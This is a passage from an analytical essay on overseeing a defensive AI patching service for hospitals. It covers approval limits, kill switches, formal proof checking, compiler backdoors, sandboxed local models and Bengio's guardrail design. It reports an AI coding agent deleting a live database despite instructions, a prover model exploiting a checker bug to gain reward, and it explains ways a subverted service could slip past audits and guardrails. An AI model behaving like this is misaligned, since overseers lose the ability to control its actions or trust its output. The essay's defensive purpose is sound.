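Amodei now thinks that transparency isn't enough. He wants mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government agency that could block a dangerous model or withdraw it. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they can fly. The comparison works less well for defensive systems already in use. Grounding an aircraft delays its passengers but keeps them safe, whereas withdrawing the model behind the patching service would leave hospitals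 open to whatever attacks came next.

Courts are even slower. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves in the future, but it takes too long to stop a bad update.

British financial regulators approach the problem through the firms that use defensive AI. In May, a joint statement by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defenses that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks. In September, the FCA and the Bank of England each published what firms had told them about using AI for defense. The FCA found that firms still relied on human specialists to confirm findings and decide how to respond. Some limited what their models could access and required human approval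 for risky actions. The Bank of England reported that firms generally considered it riskier to put a model directly into a live network and were trying isolated copies of the network instead.

Neither publication creates new rules, though UK Finance (2026) says that the Bank and its Prudential Regulation Authority plan to consult on managing cyber risk. Financial regulators can ask a bank what its defensive AI is allowed to change and who can turn it off, even if they never understand how the model works internally. For a patching service, those may be better questions than whether the model is aligned, because a bank can demonstrate the answers.

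Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, for a multilateral network of public-interest laboratories to work on safe AI and on defenses against dangerous AI. The laboratories could study their own models without a company's permission, and no single government could corrupt or close them all. However, they would need enough money and computing power to keep up with the companies, and they might still train their models in similar ways. The network remains a proposal, but UK AISI already does some of what Bengio wanted. It is publicly funded and tests models from several companies, though it belongs to one government.

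| Overseer | What it can inspect | What it can stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Nothing directly | Four organizations have agreements |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A company's controls and monitoring | Nothing directly, though a board committee should ensure repairs | Voluntary |
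| British financial regulators | How firms use and control AI | Their September publications add no new powers | Consultation planned |
| Amodei's proposed agency | Models, through mandatory outside tests | The release or continued use of a model | Proposal |
| Bengio's laboratories | Their own models, and others that companies share | Nothing, unless governments give them authority | Proposal |

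The bodies that can examine the models most closely have no power to stop them. That may be acceptable for a company's research, where a damaging report can embarrass managers into acting. But pressure of this kind is too slow for a service that can change every hospital's computers in an hour.

### Acting fast within limits

Ghanem proposes that people no longer approve everything and instead make only the decisions that no machine can take over. People should own the specification, because software can only check whether a program meets it, and somebody has to decide what the program is for. A named person or organization should answer for the result, as current laws require. People should also be able to halt the system from outside, because an attacker who has corrupted the AI has also corrupted every check that depends on it.

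A defensive AI system can act quickly within limits that an accountable person has approved in advance, which Ghanem calls an action envelope. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate, and people check a sample of these actions afterwards. Actions outside it wait for approval, and the system isn't allowed to take any that can't wait.

How much freedom an AI system should have to take an action depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the action can be undone, how soon someone must act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the outcome. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of these. He gives the example of an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The company was able to recover its data because it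 had a backup.

Applied to the patching service, the framework gives roughly these limits.

| Action | Who decides | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws on an isolated copy | The service | A test that the copy really is isolated |
| Installing a routine repair | The service, while people can veto it | Conventional tests, a trial on a few machines and automatic rollback |
| Changing login or encryption code | A person, each time | The reviewer judges the code before reading the AI's explanation |
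| Attacking a live hospital network to test it | A person, for each target | A time limit, with somebody present who can halt the test |
| Replacing the AI model or widening its limits | The accountable owner | The service may draft the change but not make it |

This would take far fewer people than the 500 or so needed to review every repair. If a tenth of the repairs touched login or encryption code, reviewing those would take about 50 people, and checking 5% of the rest would take about 23 more.

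Auditing the sample can reveal repeated failures, but it is a poor defense against a single deliberate act. If 1% of the routine repairs were bad and reviewers recognized every bad one they saw, they would have about a 60% chance of finding one on the first day and would almost certainly find one within a week. But if the service installed a single malicious repair in a year, the sample would have only a 5% chance of including it.

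Rollback has a similar weakness. It can restore the old software after a crash, but it can't undo the theft of a password. Code that lies dormant, as the SolarWinds malware did, may also not act until the trial is over. A hospital should treat a repair as reversible only if it can also undo what the new code might do while running. Repairs to programs that hold patients' records or control medical equipment would often fail that test. Ghanem himself says that physical systems need separate treatment, because people often can't reverse changes to them.

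The limits also have to be outside the service's control, or it could widen them in an ordinary update. Ghanem would not let a machine decide to disable a control, and he treats any change to the checking system as especially open to attack.

Ghanem has not reported any experiment testing the framework. He hypothesizes that auditing a sample of actions will catch more errors than approving a large number one by one, because tired reviewers approve almost anything. He also lets each organization decide what counts as serious harm, so two hospitals could both follow the framework and give the same service very different powers.

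### Who could switch it off?

Halting the patching service would mean stopping new updates while leaving existing repairs in place. The company that runs the service could do this fastest and would probably have the most information. But it would lose money and reputation by doing so, and whoever had subverted the service might control the systems the company needed to halt it.

A hospital could refuse updates on its own machines, as long as the service didn't also maintain the program that accepted them. This would protect only that hospital, and the hospital couldn't tell from its own computers whether the whole country had a problem. A government agency could see reports from every sector and order everyone to stop accepting updates, if the law gave it that authority. The supplier of the underlying AI model could withdraw it from every customer at once, but that wouldn't stop someone who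 had stolen the signing key from sending updates.

No overseer could safely halt a defensive AI service unless something else could take over the urgent repairs. Suppose each day without the service costs the country $10 million in extra break-ins, and leaving a subverted service running would cost $2 billion. A one-day halt is then worthwhile if the chance of subversion is above 0.5%. If restoring protection takes two weeks, the halt costs $140 million and is worthwhile only if the chance is above 7%. Officials who put the chance at 5% would stop the service in the first case and let it run in the second. A fallback therefore limits the damage from a halt and lets officials act on weaker evidence.

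Ghanem recommends regular drills that measure how long it takes to halt the service. A drill might also show that the off switch depends on that service, as Cloudflare's login page depended on one of the company's security checks that had failed.

A country could also take away some of the service's powers without turning it off. The country could revoke the service's permission to install anything but let it keep reporting flaws. Hospital staff could then test each report and repair the most urgent flaws by hand. A subverted service might leave some flaws out of its reports, but it could no longer change the hospitals' computers. This would work only if the hospitals had kept enough people who could make the repairs.

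## Can defenses be built that need less trust in AI?

A hospital that lets the patching service change its computers has to keep trusting the service. If the hospital buys an air filter that an AI designed, it can measure how many particles get through, and even a misaligned AI cannot change the filter afterwards. People therefore need less trust in AI if they ask it for finished products that they can check and rely less on its continuing behavior.

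That isn't always possible, because some attacks need a response while they are happening. In those cases, people can limit what an AI defender can do, or choose a kind of AI that gives them less to worry about.

### Programs that come with a proof

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. An AI that writes a new login program for a hospital, for example, can also write the proof, and nobody has to trust it to do either honestly.

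1. People write the specification, for example that nobody can open a patient's record without a valid password.
2. The AI writes the program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small checking program, which people wrote and examined beforehand, goes through the proof line by line. It confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules.
4. If any line fails, the hospital rejects the program. If every line passes, it installs exactly the program that the proof is about.

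A malicious AI could refuse to do the work, but it couldn't get a program that violates the specification past the checker unless the checker had a flaw. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) puts AI-written proofs through the same check as conventionally generated ones and concludes that using a model to propose a proof "does not require trusting the model".

People don't need to read the proof either, but they do have to understand the specification. In an example from the security company zkSecurity, a short specification describes an Ethereum virtual machine instruction that adds two 256-bit numbers and moves a pointer along by 32. The proof that follows is about 20 lines of cryptic code that only the checker needs to read.

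The best-known verified program is seL4, the small central part of an operating system. It controls which parts of a computer's memory each program can use. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. They found 144 bugs in the code while verifying it. The work took about 20 person-years, or 2.3 for every thousand lines, which is why hardly anyone verified large programs.

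AI could greatly reduce the work of proving software correct. Leonardo de Moura, creator of the proof-checking system Lean, points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but nobody proved it correct. Doing so at the seL4 team's pace would have taken about 230 person-years. More recently, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved that 239 entry points (functions that other programs can call) in 123 open-source libraries would not crash. *ProofStudio* (2026), which relays the result, notes that the proofs rely on stated assumptions about how the code runs and limits on its inputs.

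### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a program won't crash guarantees fairly little. A medical records program could have that proof and still send every patient's file to a stranger, because the proof doesn't cover where the program sends files. If the specification is wrong, the checker will accept a program that follows it and does the wrong thing.

Code around the verified part can also fail. A presentation by Lean (2026) includes a theorem that decompressing a file compressed by a particular program returns the original data. In 2026, a researcher fuzzed a verified compression program of this kind and found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One was in the code that opened archives, which had no specification. The other was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and a malicious 156-byte file could trigger it.

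*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a safety proof describes a mathematical model of how a program executes, so it protects people only as far as the physical computer matches the model. The original seL4 proof, for instance, assumed that the processor worked correctly. An article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, about Buterin's views on AI-assisted verification gives the example of an encryption program that has a perfect proof but leaks its secret key through small changes in electrical current.

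A proof still removes much of the need to trust the AI. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, formal methods don't share a language model's blind spots. People don't have to rely on the AI's skill or honesty for those faults, but they do have to trust the specification, the checker and the hardware.

### Could a smarter AI fool the checker?

Thane Ruthenis's warning about bugs in proof checkers and mistakes in human understanding was about a superintelligence, and people wrote today's checkers before any such AI existed. Both facts are less reassuring now that much weaker AIs have found bugs in those checkers.

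Some models have exploited such bugs without any sign of a plan. An older version of Lean had a search command that could report success without producing a complete proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The model had been trained with rewards for successful proofs. According to the paper, models trained this way can be expected to exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

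More serious bugs followed in the summer of 2026. Lean has a small core that does the final checking, and a flaw there can let somebody prove a false statement. A false statement implies every other statement, so such a flaw would let somebody prove anything (*The Equational Theories Project*, 2025), including the claim that a malicious login program is safe. The release notes for Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one of these flaws in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

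A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean wrongly accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker written by someone else in another programming language. According to the developers' explanation, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's core failed to check part of an unusual definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, already fixed in the current version, that made it accept the false expression there.

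According to the developers, the joint failure came from two different bugs. This contradicts *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a skeptical essay about automated proof, which blames blind spots that the checkers shared. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its author had adapted that part of the code from Lean. A second checker is therefore much more useful if its programmers write it from scratch.

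Some of the problems were outside the core. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a sham proof of the theorem, whose real proof is famously long. Lean marked it as correct because of a flaw in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The researchers came across the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These cases support Ruthenis's claim that an AI could find bugs in checkers, but they also suggest how people could respond. A checker is small, so defenders can use their own AI to search it for bugs before they rely on it. OpenAI's adversarial testing found three of the flaws that Lean's developers later fixed, and the developers had a repair for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. People can also require several independent checkers to accept a proof, without telling the AI in advance which ones. The AI would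 then have to fool all of them with a single proof. Lean (2026) warns that this is possible, since Kumar's proof exploited two bugs at once.

The people looking for flaws should also be independent of whoever built the checker. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built programs to check the answers of software that solves logic problems. The rules for interpreting those problems failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own tests had passed completely every time. One reviewer found that the system approved a false result because two of its parts read a specially written name differently.

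Ruthenis is more persuasive about human understanding. People can write a clear specification for a login program, but nobody knows how to write one for "this superintelligence will keep its promises". If the AI wrote that specification, people could verify the proof correctly and still not know what they had proved. Formal verification works best for narrow claims that people can state themselves.

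### Catching a compromised tool

Even if people understand a program completely, the tools that prepare it might change it. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could add a backdoor that would not appear in any source code.

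When Thompson's compiler compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that lets the attacker in. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds the instructions for making both changes. The attacker can then delete those instructions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but if they use the existing compiler to build a new one, the new one will have the backdoor too.

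David Wheeler, a computer scientist, showed how to catch this with a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one B.

1. Use B to compile A's source code. The result should behave like an honest version of A, although its machine code will look different because B translates differently.
2. Use that new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

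If A is clean and was built from that source by an earlier copy of itself, it should exactly match the copy built through B. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the two will differ, because the copy built through B lacks the hidden instructions. Wheeler used the method to detect corruption that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately put in a Lisp compiler. He also confirmed that a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, matched its source.

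Compiler B doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It could contain a backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't reproduce the one in A. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, and people can choose B after the attacker has finished. The method requires that a compiler always produces the same output from the same input. It also only shows that the machine code matches the source, so somebody still has to check the source.

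Customers of the patching service could use the same idea. If separate organizations compiled the source of each update and compared the results, they would notice code that an attacker had added during the build, as one did at SolarWinds. The AI model itself is much harder to check than the updates it produces. This method wouldn't work on it because a model has no source code that explains its behavior, and retraining it from scratch would be expensive and probably wouldn't produce an identical copy.

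### Protection that doesn't make decisions

Passive protection avoids even the problem of specifying what software should do. An air filter, for instance, makes no decisions, and people can calculate how much it helps. If an infected person releases virus at a steady rate, the amount in well-mixed air settles at about

*C* = *G* / (*V* × *λ*)

where *G* is the amount released per hour, *V* is the volume of the room and *λ* is the number of times per hour that clean air replaces the room's air. A room with 2 air changes an hour from its windows and another 6 from a filter has 8 in total, so the concentration falls to a quarter of what it was. That would be enough for the fourfold reduction in transmission that Buterin supposes, if transmission fell in proportion. It wouldn't help as much when people talk face to face, because they breathe each other's air before the filter can clean it.

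Filters need new parts and working fans, but a technician can maintain them without trusting an AI. The hospital should still avoid a filter that an AI controls over the internet, because an attacker could switch it off. There are passive protections for computers too. A one-way data link lets a power station send out its readings while physically preventing commands from coming in. A backup on a disconnected disk survives an attack on the network, although the copy may already contain the attacker's code.

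Such measures fit Buterin's preference for armoring the sheep, since an AI that took over a warehouse of filters would gain very little. Kokotajlo shares this preference when there is a choice. He says the world would be better if everything were so well defended that violent crime was impossible and nobody needed the police. But he thinks people sometimes don't have that choice and should decide case by case.

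Whether defenses can rely less on AI depends largely on how many targets there are and what it costs to protect each one. A country can filter the air in its hospitals and schools, but it can't keep everyone in body armor all day. Screening orders at a limited number of DNA manufacturers is also easier than protecting every person from whatever someone might make. Buterin admits that his biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). He thinks people could find ways to defend against both, but some of those defenses would have to detect and stop an attack.

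Countries could share the job of policing instead of giving it to one AI that watches the whole world. Kokotajlo wants them to coordinate how they regulate AGI development, and compares this to the UN Security Council, where no single member is in charge. He thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. Other participants doubted that the major powers would agree to it. If the powers did agree, governments rather than an AI defender would hold the power to enforce rules.

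### Giving the defender less power

Where people need an active AI defender, they can limit the damage it can do if it turns out to be bad. They still have to trust its ongoing behavior, but only within those limits.

Staged updates are the simplest limit. The patching service installs a repair on a few machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. If a bad repair crashes a share *f* of machines at random, the chance of seeing at least one crash among *n* machines is

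1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a repair crashes one machine in 1,000, testing it on 3,000 machines gives a 95% chance of seeing the problem. That calculation doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, because malicious code could be written to run only at one particular hospital.

Waiting also carries a risk, because attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw, which makes every machine outside the trial easier to attack. The service will therefore need a way to skip the trial in emergencies. A subverted service would label its malicious update an emergency, so someone outside the service has to decide which updates are urgent.

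Rollback makes it easier to recover from a bad update, as Cloudflare's engineers found when they restored an older list. The hospital should keep old versions where the service can't alter or delete them. It should also control who can order a rollback, because restoring an old version brings back the flaws that later updates fixed. An attacker who could force a rollback could use one of those flaws instead of having to find a new one.

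Narrow permissions can contain a bad defender even if nobody notices that it is bad. The hospital could divide the patching service into an AI that reads a copy of the code, another that writes repairs, and an ordinary program that installs them. Neither AI would have access to the live machines. Something has to enforce this division, and a verified system such as seL4 is well suited to the job because it can confine each program to its assigned memory and devices. In a DARPA program in the 2010s, professional hackers who were given control of one computer partition on an unmanned helicopter running seL4 could not break out of it to reach the flight controls.

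*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) would apply the idea to each action that an AI agent takes. The agent would submit a formal plan, and a logic program would have to prove the plan safe before the agent could carry it out. This could stop an agent from sending a password to a stranger, if somebody had written a rule against it. It would be harder to write a rule that permits useful repairs and forbids every subtly harmful one. An AI that patches a login program needs permission to change it, and the same permission would let the AI add a backdoor.

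If these limits fail, people need to manage without the defender for a while. In December 2015, attackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over computers at three power companies. The companies restored power within hours, largely because workers drove to substations and switched the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them.

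The patching service's customers would need something similar. People couldn't write 2,000 repairs a day, but they might only need to write the urgent ones. If 20 a day were urgent and each took an engineer two days, 40 engineers could keep up. The engineers would have to practice regularly on real software with the service turned off, using their own tools and offline copies of the code.

### An AI that needs your permission

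*My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes a small defensive setup that Buterin built for himself. He runs an AI model on his own laptop, inside a sandbox that lets it see only the files he has chosen. Because the model runs locally, no company can withdraw it and he doesn't have to send his private data to a remote server. A separate program lets the model read his messages and write to him, but he must approve anything it sends to anyone else. For cryptocurrency, he suggests letting a model spend up to $100 a day without asking.

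Buterin calls this a new form of two-factor confirmation, with a person and a model as the two factors. People get distracted and can't remember every known scam, while models are vulnerable to attacks designed to mislead them. If each missed 10% of scams independently, only 1% would get past both. When he tested his system by asking it to send a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him to reconsider the second time.

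Because Buterin uses an open model, an attacker can download the same one and rewrite a scam until the model misses it. The person would then be the only check left, and would miss 10% of these scams. If millions of people used the same model, a scam that got past one copy might get past them all. Buterin would like many groups to maintain different scam detectors, which would make such an attack harder.

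His model is also weaker than the best commercial ones. It once calculated that walking from Paris to Rome and back would cover 312.5 kilometers, when the true distance is 2,768. It couldn't write a difficult piece of cryptographic code that Claude completed on its first attempt. Buterin suggests using remote models for the hardest work while hiding the user's identity and removing private details from the request. The user would then depend on a company's model again, though the company would learn less about them.

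Owning a model also doesn't make it loyal. Buterin worries about hidden backdoors, since developers usually publish an open model's parameters without the data and methods that produced them. Kokotajlo's objection is more basic. In the ending of AI 2027 where almost everyone dies, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so moving it to a laptop wouldn't help. The sandbox and the approval step are useful because they restrict even a disloyal model, but they suit one person with a few important messages a day much better than a hospital with thousands of repairs.

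Defensive AI may also arrive too late, because people can often see a use for it long before anyone builds it. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis that other AIs had caused.

### An AI with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would build the defender without goals. Scientist AI, the design he and his colleagues proposed in 2025, could serve as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's planned action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was above a limit that people had set.

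A system that only estimates probabilities would, if it worked as intended, have no reason to seek power or help another AI take over. People would still have to trust that its estimates were accurate and that training hadn't given it hidden goals. If it were used as a guardrail on an AI agent, the agent might also search for an action whose danger the guardrail underestimated. These problems would last as long as the guardrail was in use, because it would have to judge each new action correctly.

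The estimates would need to be very precise. Suppose that blocking a harmless repair costs the country $10,000 and a disastrous repair costs $1 billion. Blocking a repair is then worthwhile if its chance of causing a disaster is above 1 in 100,000. But if all 2,000 daily repairs were just below that limit, the country could expect a disaster about every 50 days. To be 95% confident that the disaster rate among approved repairs was below 1 in 100,000, people would need to see about 300,000 approved repairs in a row without a disaster, which would take 150 days. Even that result might not apply once attackers started trying to fool the guardrail.

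The proposal is still attractive because the system that judges repairs doesn't carry them out. A guardrail that can only block repairs can't install a backdoor, though it could leave hospitals unprotected by blocking too many. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can understand what the best agents' actions will do as well as those agents can.

### Where active defense is hard to replace

The approaches protect against different threats, and people can combine them.

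| Threat | Formal verification | Passive protection | Limited authority | A different kind of defender | Is active AI hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in old software | Works for parts that developers can specify and prove | Isolation limits the damage | Trials catch some bad repairs | Adds little | Yes, for finding flaws quickly at scale |
| A malicious update | Catches violations of the specification | Offline backups help recovery | Slows its spread | A guardrail might block it | Less so |
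| An intruder with a stolen password | Adds little, since the password is valid | One-way links protect some machines | Restricts what the account can reach | Human approval protects risky actions | Yes, for noticing strange behavior in time |
| An airborne disease | Adds little | Filters and ultraviolet lamps reduce the spread | Adds little | Adds little | Only partly, for identifying the disease and designing vaccines |
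| Dangerous DNA orders | Hard to define every danger | Adds little | People review doubtful orders | A guardrail might estimate the danger | Yes, because new designs keep appearing |
| Scams and persuasion | Adds little | Adds little | Spending limits and delays help | Local AI can warn its owner | Yes, for recognizing new tricks |
| Small armed drones | Adds little | Walls and nets help in some places | Restricts the defender's weapons | Human approval may be too slow | Probably |

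A defensive AI can be hard to replace without having much power. An AI that finds a flaw in old software can provide an input that crashes the program, which people can test without trusting the AI. A scam detector can warn somebody without having access to their bank account. The intruder and the drones are harder cases because the defender may have to act within seconds, before anyone can check the evidence. A hospital could let an AI disconnect one suspicious computer for ten minutes but require a person to approve anything longer. Even a ten-minute disconnection may be too much to allow if the machine under attack keeps a patient alive.
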